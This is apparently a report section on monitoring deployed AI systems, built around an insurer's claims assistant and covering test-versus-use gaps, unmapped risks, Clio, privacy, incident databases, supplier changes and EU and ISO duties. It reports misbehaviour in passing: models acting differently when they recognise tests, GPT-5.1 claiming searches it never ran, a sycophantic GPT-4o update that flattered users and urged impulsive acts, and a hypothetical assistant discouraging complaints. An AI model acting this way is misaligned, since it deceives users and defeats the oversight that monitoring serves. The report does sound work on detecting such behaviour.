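For tests, the objection mainly supports production monitoring. A real customer's claim has none of the artificial features of a test, and a team can compare the assistant's behaviour in the two settings. If the assistant opens unneeded files in 0.1% of test claims and 2% of real ones, something differs between test and use, whether or not recognition is the cause. The insurer can narrow the gap by building its tests from past claims. The comparison works only for behaviour that is common enough to measure in both settings.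 If a behaviour appears in none of 1,000 test runs and none of 1,000 live cases, its true rates could still differ by up to 0.3 percentage points, by the rule of three.

If monitoring covers everything the assistant does, an assistant that behaves well because it is monitored still treats customers properly, and an organisation mostly cares about results. However, managers often respond to a good record by reducing the checks, and a record obtained under full monitoring is poor evidence of how the assistant would behave with less. The insurer should reduce checks gradually, if at all, and measure outcomes after each step.

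Another response is to rely on controls and evidence that do not depend on how the model is disposed to act. A look-up tool that blocks access to unrelated files does so whatever the model has inferred about its situation. Bank statements show which payments went out, and customers can describe the letters they received. Such evidence is strong for concrete harms like wrong payments, but weaker for conduct that leaves no trace outside the text, such as a letter that discourages a valid claim.

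The objection applies most strongly to the calibration of the monitors themselves. A team measures a judge's sensitivity on bad cases it already has, which it either planted or happened to catch in an earlier check. If the model's behaviour in real use differs from both kinds of case, the judge's true sensitivity could be well below the measured figure, and the formula for correcting its count would give a precise but wrong answer. Random human review of real cases reduces this risk, although it is slow and limited by what the reviewers can recognise.

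Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation were acting on other organisations' real systems. An organisation therefore cannot rely on an agent to recognise when its actions have real consequences, and should set the agent's permissions as if every action does.

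## Finding risks that the map left out

Most of the checks described so far start from a risk that somebody has already thought of. The main objection to monitoring against a map is that it will miss the rest. The argument has four steps:

1. Monitoring looks where the map points.
2. The organisation made the map before real use began.
3. Some serious failures appear only in use.
4. Monitoring that follows the map will therefore miss those failures.

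Monitoring mostly covers the risks on the map. The insurer's test of its filter can find only leaks of personal data, however often the team runs it. But checks on outcomes can find problems other than the ones that prompted them. An assessor who recalculates the payments on closed claims will find a wrong payment whatever caused it. People who read randomly selected letters may also notice a threatening sentence that nobody asked them to look for.

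The age of the map matters less if the organisation keeps revising it, as NIST asks. But a revision based only on metrics chosen from the old map will have the same gaps.

Some failures appear only in use, but a developer can find some of them before release by simulating that use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has tried on its GPT-5 models. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.

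The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In that period OpenAI knew of one significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT, which it calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have caught this before release, which is encouraging, but this is a single and fairly common behaviour. The method was less reliable at predicting how often the behaviour would occur in a later model, GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

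The insurer already tests new versions of its assistant on old claims, and it could also read the drafts from those tests for anything odd. Reading them would not show how claimants react to the new letters, and the insurer could not have done this before its first release, when it had no earlier drafts or letters to compare. The objection therefore holds against a team that monitors only mapped risks, but a team that also searches for unmapped ones can partly answer it, depending on how well it searches.

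### MEASURE 3.1 to 3.3

Under MEASURE 3.1 of the AI RMF, organisations should have the people, methods and records to regularly identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". NIST suggests comparing feedback from users and communities with internal measures of performance. If the insurer's payment error rate stays at 2% while complaints about payments double, some errors may be occurring where the metric does not measure them. NIST also suggests asking support staff whether the logs and explanations they have are good enough to trace a problem.

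MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or that have no metric. Its suggestions include ways for people to get faulty outputs corrected, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), research with users, and work with affected communities. Someone should be responsible for tracking these risks and recording, at least roughly, how often they occur and how severe they are.

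Under MEASURE 3.3, organisations should give users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and build the results into their evaluation metrics. NIST suggests measuring how many people know about the reporting channel and how many use it. If hardly anyone knows about the channel, it will receive few complaints even when the system is causing problems.

So the framework does not limit monitoring to the map. But MEASURE 3.2 requires organisations only to consider approaches to tracking, and none of the three items sets a minimum effort. A team under pressure can easily postpone an open-ended search, because the delay crosses no threshold. The insurer could give the search its own row in the monitoring register, with an owner, a fixed number of hours a month, and a date for reporting findings.

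### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed four kinds of check:

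- Offline evaluations tested such things as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality on prepared data. The results generally looked good.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt "slightly off", but sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and at answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
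- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it.

No launch check measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. A few testers were uneasy, but OpenAI launched because its metrics were good, and it has since called this the wrong decision.

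The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

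After the release, staff spent two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. In the terms of the AI RMF, the risk had been mapped but had no metric, so a longer list of risks would not have helped.

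But OpenAI's picture of how people used ChatGPT was out of date. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a job than to someone choosing a title for a slide. With a current list of uses, OpenAI might have given sycophancy a higher priority.

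Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, gave spot checks more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some releases. It also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The insurer could adopt a similar rule on qualitative evidence with little effort. If two reviewers independently said that the letters seemed wrong, someone would read 100 of them before the next release, even if neither reviewer could name the fault.

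### Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect

Attendees at NIST's 2025 workshops named two problems that help explain why the good numbers misled OpenAI. Rao and colleagues report that attendees saw both as major challenges, even for organisations with well-balanced incentives.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once people use it to control something. A thumbs-up usually goes with a good answer, but a model trained to earn more thumbs-ups can do so either by improving its answers or by flattering the user. The A/B test also relied partly on this kind of rating, so flattery could raise the model's score there too.

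The same thing could happen to the insurer's measure of the share of letters that handlers approve without opening the claim file. If managers tie a bonus to that figure, it could fall from 5% to zero even if handlers check no more carefully. NIST warns under MEASURE 2.13 that people can game measurements. One protection is to keep some measures, such as the share of planted wrong drafts that handlers catch, out of targets and training.

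The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data are easy to get, named after an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Most organisations have plenty of data on clicks, response times, retention and completed tasks. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that such figures show whether a system achieves the deployer's goals. They do not show whether it helps users check its answers, or how much work it leaves them in correcting errors. The insurer, for example, has exact timings for each letter but no data on the claimant who read one and gave up. More timings would not fill that gap, so it has to collect a different kind of data.

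### Complaints and unusual cases

Complaints are the easiest way to find risks that the map left out, and user feedback was among the signals that alerted OpenAI within days. A smaller organisation receives far fewer complaints. If a new fault affects 100 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly letters and one affected customer in 50 complains, the insurer receives two complaints a month, and they may go to different people. An attendee quoted by Rao and colleagues expected customers to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy.

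Some harms also suppress the complaints that would reveal them. If the assistant tells claimants that complaining will delay their payment, complaints will fall, and the dashboard will show an improvement. Sycophancy can also go unreported, because the people it misleads may enjoy it. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is doing no harm, which is another reason for the insurer to telephone a sample of claimants.

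Another method is to collect cases that are unusual in any respect and group them by similarity. The insurer could collect drafts that handlers rewrote heavily, claims on which the assistant took far more steps than normal, and letters that led to a phone call. Forty rewritten drafts may seem unrelated until grouping shows that 25 of them concern holiday homes. Someone then reads a few cases from each group to find out what went wrong. This method misses faults that look normal, such as a fluent letter based on the wrong edition of a policy.

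### Clio and its successors

Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) groups ordinary conversations as well as unusual ones. Anthropic built it to study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and sorts the embeddings into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. An analyst can start from a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones, without deciding in advance what to look for.

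In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can find problems that checks on single conversations would miss. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Staff also ran Clio after the October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, because they knew they could not anticipate every risk. In another study, they compared Clio's results with those of the company's safety classifiers and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and had often missed translations of sexually explicit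 text.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the tool's limits. It finds patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. It cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. It covers only what people typed, so it does not show what they did next.

In 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

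Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the clusters can exaggerate harm. If the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them, and may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the answer lacked a caveat. Giving the model a "nothing notable" option reduces the problem. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is. Clusters can suggest a risk to add to the map, but an organisation then needs a separate count of how often it occurs, for instance from a model judge that people have checked.

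### Privacy and detail

Monitoring for unknown risks works best with detailed records, but these are also the most private. Rare, serious harms form the smallest clusters, which privacy rules remove. Suppose the insurer discards any cluster with fewer than 50 claims, and the assistant writes insensitively to 20 bereaved claimants a month. A monthly analysis would miss the problem. Pooling three months of claims would bring the cluster to 60, but only after 60 people had received such a letter.

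Anthropic deals with this by using Clio in two ways. For research, it drops small clusters and has a model remove any summary that contains private information. For safety investigations, it skips both steps, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

The case for privacy is that people tell an assistant about illnesses, debts and family quarrels to get help, and may stop if they think someone is reading. Removing names protects them only weakly, because the remaining details can still identify a person. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical conversations and found that an outsider who already knew a little about a user could often extract that user's medical history from the summaries. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

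Anthropic had commissioned an audit from a group at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying and failing to re-identify users from the material intended for publication. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit assumed an adversary who only reads what Anthropic publishes, whereas their adversary also adds conversations to the data. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult in practice, because it discloses the sampling period only after a study. The two results are compatible because they concern different adversaries. The disagreement is over which adversary to plan for, and it matters more as more outsiders help design studies.

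Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of layers of precautions. It requires that, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the analysis, ε sets the strength of the guarantee and δ is a small allowance for failure. When ε is low, the published results are almost equally likely whether or not a given conversation was in the data, so they reveal little about that conversation.

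*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google and compares its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. The topic coverage score fell from 0.723 at the loosest privacy setting to 0.078 at the strictest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Yet at every setting, a model grader preferred the private summaries to the ordinary ones in more than 60% of comparisons. Well-written summaries can therefore hide the loss of most topics, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding the unexpected. The guarantee also applies only to single conversations, so it gives weaker protection to a person who has had many.

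The insurer would sensibly use an arrangement close to Anthropic's. Many staff could see summaries of large groups of claims, while a few named reviewers could open individual files, recording a reason each time. The insurer should also list what its monitoring leaves out. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. Their study would have missed any fault that occurs only with attached files. Claimants send insurers photographs and repair bills, so the same exclusion at an insurer could leave out a large share of the work.

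### Incident databases and field studies

Public databases of AI incidents let an organisation learn from other people's failures. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) collects 9,705 news articles from three of these databases: the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Because the databases depend heavily on news coverage, they are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail.

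*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between an incident and a database. Someone has to recognise that AI caused the harm, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. The filters' biases multiply. If each filter passes half of the dramatic incidents that reach it, about 6% end up in the database. If each passes a fifth of the undramatic ones, only 0.16% do, which makes undramatic incidents look about 40 times rarer relative to dramatic ones than they are.

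Studies that use the databases report the same weakness. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that harms such as growing dependency on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

Entries can also arrive days to months late, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). A roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) includes an incident from 18 March in which advice from an AI agent at Meta reportedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. The database added it in May at the earliest. An insurer could use the entry to consider whether its own assistant might do the same. It should not estimate the likelihood from the number of similar entries, because nobody knows how many systems ran without incident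 or how many incidents went unreported.

Field studies look at the system where people use it. A researcher might spend two weeks beside the insurer's claims handlers and interview some of the claimants who received letters. This can reveal behaviour that the insurer's logs don't record, such as a handler pasting claims into a private chatbot account. Workshop attendees told NIST that organisations often do not know which AI services their staff use on personal devices. But field studies are slow and small. One attendee complained that approval can take months even for studies that are exempt from the full rules on human subjects, by which time the system may have changed. People may also work more carefully while someone is watching, and a two-week visit in June will not show what handlers do in the week after a winter storm.

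## Dividing monitoring between developers, deployers and suppliers

Every owner in the insurer's monitoring register works for the insurer, but other companies make and run parts of the system. A supplier trained the language model and operates the servers it runs on. Suppose the insurer also bought its filter, as a program installed on the insurer's own computers. Each company then holds only part of the evidence about how well the assistant works.

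| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, the model's internals, its own changes, and patterns of use across all customers | Whether a payment was right, or what a letter led the claimant to do |
| Deployer (the insurer) | Claim files, handlers' corrections, payments, complaints and appeals | Training data, the model's internals, changes on the supplier's servers, and other customers' failures |
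| Component supplier (the filter's maker) | Its own code and tests | The model's internals, the letters the filter processes, and any details it misses |

The developer and the deployer can each miss a fault that their combined records would reveal. Suppose the model gets the payment badly wrong in one of every 20,000 drafts. The insurer, with 10,000 drafts a month, sees one such error every two months and attributes it to chance. If the developer has 300 customers of that size, its model makes 150 such errors a month. But the developer doesn't know the right payments, so the errors look like ordinary answers.

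Rao and colleagues describe two such gaps. Outsiders have little direct view of a model's properties, and the industry has no mature way to share information. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that developers do not know how people use their models unless deployers find out and tell them. They also cite an exercise, described by Shah and colleagues, in which teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, which most deployers lack, and the team without access failed.

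Some obstacles to sharing are legal. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent, and a supplier's privacy commitments to business customers may stop it from sharing their logs. Other obstacles are commercial. Attendees at the NIST workshops complained that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. When the model fails on a claim, the insurer can avoid part of the problem by rewriting the claim with invented names and checking that the model still fails on it. It can then send the supplier the rewritten claim, with the date and model version.

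Attendees also asked who should monitor and who should fix the problems found through monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. A reasonable starting rule is that the party able to see a signal monitors it, the party able to change the component repairs it, and a contract requires each to inform the other. The insurer would measure wrong payments, and the model's supplier would measure faults on its servers. The filter's maker would rely on the insurer to send examples of details the filter missed.

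The division changes if the insurer runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download. The developer cannot change the insurer's copy, but it also cannot see how the insurer uses that copy or withdraw it if it proves faulty. The insurer then has to monitor the servers as well as the letters.

### When a supplier changes the model without notice

The supplier replaces the model that the insurer's software calls, keeps the same model name, and tells nobody. The new version calculates payments as well as the old one but writes shorter letters. It omits the right to appeal from 3% of refusal letters, up from 0.2%. The insurer refuses 1,500 claims a month, so defective drafts rise from three a month to 45. The measure in the register's row for the language model is payment errors, which have not changed. Handlers will catch some of the defective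 drafts, but they will find a missing sentence harder to notice than a wrong one.

An automatic check for the appeal paragraph in every refusal letter would catch this fault on the first day, whatever caused it. The insurer should have such a check for every requirement it can state exactly. For changes that no check covers, it has four other protections, and the same example shows what each one can and cannot catch.

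Version pinning means the insurer's software requests one dated version of the model instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to its newest version. Pinning would have prevented this fault for as long as the supplier kept the old version available. But it holds only the model constant, so it would not have prevented the server faults that worsened Claude's answers in 2025, or the changes Anthropic made to the product around the model that affected Claude Code in 2026. A pinned model can also become out of date, for instance when the law on claims changes.

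Regression prompts are a fixed set of inputs, each with written criteria for an acceptable answer, that a team runs on a schedule and after every known change. If the insurer's set includes 60 claims that call for a refusal, one run of the new version has an 84% chance of producing at least one letter without the right to appeal. The old version would do so in 11% of runs, so a single failure is ambiguous. Five runs would produce about nine failures with the new version and fewer than one with the old, a clear enough difference to act on. But if the new version fails only on an unusual kind of refusal, repeating the same 60 claims adds little, and the insurer needs more varied claims.

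A team's regression prompts cover only what the team thought to include, and they go out of date as policies and claims change. They can also miss faults that affect few requests, as Anthropic's evaluations missed its routing fault.

In a staged release, the insurer sends a small share of claims to the new version and compares the results before moving the rest. The insurer can do this only if it has pinned the old version, because otherwise an unannounced change can reach every claim at once. Early stages can also be too small to reveal a fault. With 5% of claims, the new version would write about 17 refusals in a week, and there is a 60% chance that all of them would mention the right to appeal. A longer trial does not help if the team compares the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it tested its sycophantic update on users.

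A notice clause in the contract obliges the supplier to announce changes in advance. The clause gives the insurer time to run its regression prompts and begin a staged release, though it does not detect changes itself. The notice period should therefore be longer than those two steps take. A clause that covers only new models would leave out changes to the supplier's own instructions to the model, its safety filters, default settings and servers. Attendees at the NIST workshops also had trouble keeping up with vendors who add features to existing products, because someone has to check beforehand that each feature complies with policy and that the organisation can monitor it.

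Even a broad notice clause fails when a change seems too routine for the supplier to announce, like the load-balancing change that worsened Anthropic's routing fault. The insurer should therefore also require notice after the event, with the dates and versions affected, so that it can find the letters written in that period.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act settles part of this division for high-risk AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not handling household claims, so the claims assistant is probably outside the list. If the insurer also buys a system that prices life insurance, the company that developed it and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the insurer is the deployer.

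| Article | Who acts | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life, in a way that supports monitoring by both parties |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Run a documented monitoring system, based on a plan, that collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life |
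| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

The reporting limit in Article 73 is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authority.

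These duties reflect what each party can see. The provider of the pricing system could notice that prices had risen in one district, but only the insurer knows what claims followed. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so a provider that needs claims data regularly should secure it by contract. The parties should also agree to keep logs for longer than the six-month minimum, because evidence of unfair pricing in life insurance can take years to accumulate.

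If the insurer instead builds the pricing system on a bought language model, the insurer is both provider and deployer, and the model's developer is a supplier. Article 25 requires the insurer and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the insurer needs to comply with the Act. A notice clause would fit naturally in that agreement.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

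The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to EU safety legislation. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the Annex III group as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The life insurance system belongs to this group.

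The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 25 and 26. In practice, providers probably do not have to comply with Articles 72 and 73 before the later dates either, because those articles concern only high-risk systems and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Formally, Articles 72 and 73 may have applied since August 2026, because they are in a different chapter, which the stated reasons for the delay do not mention.

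Before the Omnibus, the European Commission had to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. It must now publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and the European Union describes the template as voluntary in its stated reasons. The plan itself remains compulsory as part of the system's technical documentation. If the Commission publishes the guidance on the deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to adapt their plans.

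Many existing systems may remain exempt from these duties for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A life insurance system first sold in 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 72 for years. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply, so both parties have another reason to record model versions.

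Two smaller amendments affect the division of work. Breaching the Article 25 duty to make a written agreement can now lead to fines. Where the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, it will usually report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The exceptions include some systems from financial institutions.

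### What a monitoring plan contains

Until the Commission's guidance appears, providers can use a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). It predates the Omnibus and quotes the old provision on the template, but most of its advice does not depend on that provision. It recommends choosing indicators from the risk assessment, capturing and storing the data, setting alerts, and giving supervisors an interface for examining them. Each indicator consists of a measurement, an acceptable range, and an explanation of what a measurement outside that range means.

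According to AESIA, the documentation should contain at least:

- For each indicator, its data source, normal range and any associated risk.
- The methods for collecting, sending and storing the data, and how long the provider keeps them.
- Every alert, with the indicators that trigger it.
- Every continuous or periodic monitoring task, with its purpose, frequency, person responsible and method of recording the result.
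- A draft incident report and a list of training activities.

The insurer's monitoring register already contains much of this. It also has a column for the response to each threshold breach, which the Spanish list lacks and a provider should add.

The guide's sample figures should be used with care. For a system whose inputs average 6.8 tokens, it accepts any average from 1 to 100, so the average input could become more than 14 times as long without triggering an alert. The guide also recommends keeping a history of test results, because a fall in accuracy from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2% shows a trend even though every result is above a 98% minimum. This is good advice, but with 1,000 test cases these figures mean two, four and eight errors, and the increase could be chance. With 10,000 cases, the decline would be clear.

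AESIA describes the deployer's role as mainly reporting incidents and abnormal behaviour to the provider, and mentions suspending a system when the provider cannot be reached. Article 26 is stricter on both points because it requires the deployer to monitor the system and to suspend it as soon as there is reason to suspect a danger.

### Federal agencies in the United States

M-25-21, the White House memorandum of April 2025, requires federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI continuously for performance and adverse effects. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum applies to agencies, not their suppliers, so an agency that buys a model has to obtain the supplier's data through its contract, as the insurer does.

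### Do legal duties outrun monitoring methods?

*Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) argues that there is a structural gap between what regulators expect and what is technically possible. Correct answers are often unavailable at scale, there is no standard way to detect drift in systems whose outputs vary, and user feedback is often biased or too sparse. If nobody can reliably measure harm to users, providers may not know how to comply. Gauci overstates the NIST findings by saying that no validated methods exist, since Rao and colleagues describe the methods as "nascent". But the difficulties are real, and Gauci proposes a modest remedy of harmonised standards and clearer guidance on monitoring plans.

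In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues more broadly that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In Raposo's view, the Omnibus changes are more cosmetic than real and have only given the EU more time. Article 72 supports part of this argument, because it still requires a provider to evaluate whether its system continues to comply with the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, and a later deadline does not make compliance easier to measure.

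One argument for the duties is that Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risks and the technology, and prescribes no metric. A provider can already review random samples, follow up complaints and keep version logs. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and late preparation by national authorities, not to the duties being impossible to meet. Waiting for validated methods would also leave fewer companies with a reason to pay for developing them. Attendees at the NIST workshops said that without demand from customers there is no incentive to build monitoring, and that developers and deployers face few requirements to worry about harm.

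What a provider must monitor depends largely on how regulators interpret the duty to evaluate compliance. AESIA gives the example of a system that recommends employees for promotion, and acknowledges that it is hard to know whether the system was right to pass someone over. It suggests a control group, in which managers decide some promotions without the system. Suppose a company makes 500 promotions a year, 50 of them in the control group, and about 80% of promotions work out well. The two groups' success rates would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a year. Even a conscientious provider could therefore easily miss a ten-point fall in the system's success rate.

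Providers can comply with Article 72 using existing methods if it requires a diligent search and an honest account of what remains uncertain, but many cannot if it requires them to know that accuracy has not fallen. The Commission could adopt the first interpretation in its guidance and ask each provider to state how large a fault its monitoring would probably detect, and how soon. Regulators could then reject a monitoring plan that would detect only very large faults, even if it listed many indicators.

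## What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for in operation and monitoring

The insurer's claims assistant is probably outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, but a bank that sells the insurer's policies might still want outside assurance that somebody monitors the assistant. The insurer could offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. How much the bank can infer from it depends on what the standard requires and what an auditor checks.

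### How the standard is built

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation directs its work with AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which cover context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. ISO's standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) use the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, so a company that follows one of them can extend its existing processes. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, built on its information security system to do this for an assistant based on large language models.

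Clauses 4 to 10 fill only about 12 pages, while the controls in Annex A fill four and the guidance in Annex B fills 25. Annex B uses the same numbering as Annex A, so B.6.2.6 is the guidance for control A.6.2.6.

An organisation can leave out controls, but it must write a statement of applicability that lists the controls it needs and justifies each one it includes or leaves out. The statement must also reflect every risk the organisation has identified and the controls that address it. A company that sells training data but runs no AI system could probably justify leaving out A.6.2.6, but the insurer could not, because its assistant handles 10,000 claims a month. The bank should ask for the statement along with the certificate, because the certificate does not show which controls the insurer adopted.

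### Guidance that is both "normative" and optional

ISO/IEC label Annexes C and D "informative", or background, but Annex B is "normative", which makes it part of what an organisation follows when it claims to meet the standard. However, most of Annex B is worded as recommendations. In ISO's drafting conventions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001* note that the controls in Annex A use "shall", while Annex B consists mostly of "should" statements to follow where possible.

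The label and the verb are compatible, because a binding part of a standard can contain recommendations. Recommendations limit what an auditor can demand, since the standard defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. The auditor can record a nonconformity against A.6.2.6 if the insurer has never defined how it will monitor the assistant. If the insurer's monitoring differs from the guidance in Annex B, the auditor can ask how its method meets the control, but the difference alone is not a nonconformity.

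The auditor can be stricter about the insurer's own commitments, because the standard's definition of a requirement includes needs and expectations that an organisation states in its documents. If the monitoring register commits the insurer to testing the filter every week and staff test it only once a month, the auditor can record a nonconformity, even though the standard does not require weekly tests. This gives a cautious organisation a reason to commit to less. A team that plans monthly tests and carries them all out will pass more easily than one that plans weekly tests and misses five in a year, although the second team tests the filter nearly four times as often.

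Summaries of the standard often don't distinguish its controls from its guidance. The consultancy AvISO uses "should" when describing A.6.2.6, so a reader might mistake the control for a recommendation. *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.6*, from the compliance software company ISMS.online, uses "must" for details that come from the guidance. A team preparing for an audit therefore needs the text of the standard itself.

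### What B.6.2.6 covers

AvISO reports that the control includes, at a minimum, system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The guidance in B.6.2.6 expands on each of these and adds further points.

ISMS.online divides monitoring into tracking general errors and failures, and checking with production data that the system performs within expected limits. At the insurer, a count of failed look-ups in the document store would serve the first purpose, and the weekly comparison with handlers' own calculations would serve the second. MEASURE 2.4 also covers behaviour, whereas the ISO control covers performance. The standard defines performance as a measurable result that may rest on qualitative findings, so the insurer can treat improper look-ups of customers' files as a performance result. But it has to set an objective for these look-ups itself, and a team that thinks of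 performance as accuracy may not do so.

**Learning and drift.** Some systems keep learning from production data after release, so their behaviour can change without a new version. The consultancy Thamer James describes continuous monitoring as a requirement for these systems. Other systems stay the same while the cases they handle change, and monitoring shows when they need retraining to keep meeting their design goals. This second group includes machine-learning models that stopped learning at release, such as the insurer's bought language model, because they can become less accurate as their inputs drift. Thamer James describes the group as products without machine learning, which is too narrow.

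The boundary is less clear in practice. Suppose the insurer starts storing approved letters as examples for the assistant to imitate. The model itself does not change, but if a handler approves a letter containing a mistake, the assistant may repeat the mistake in later drafts. The insurer should therefore monitor the assistant as it would a system that learns, for instance by running fixed test claims with the current examples each day. Retraining is the wrong remedy for many faults, such as an out-of-date index, and the insurer cannot retrain its supplier's model.

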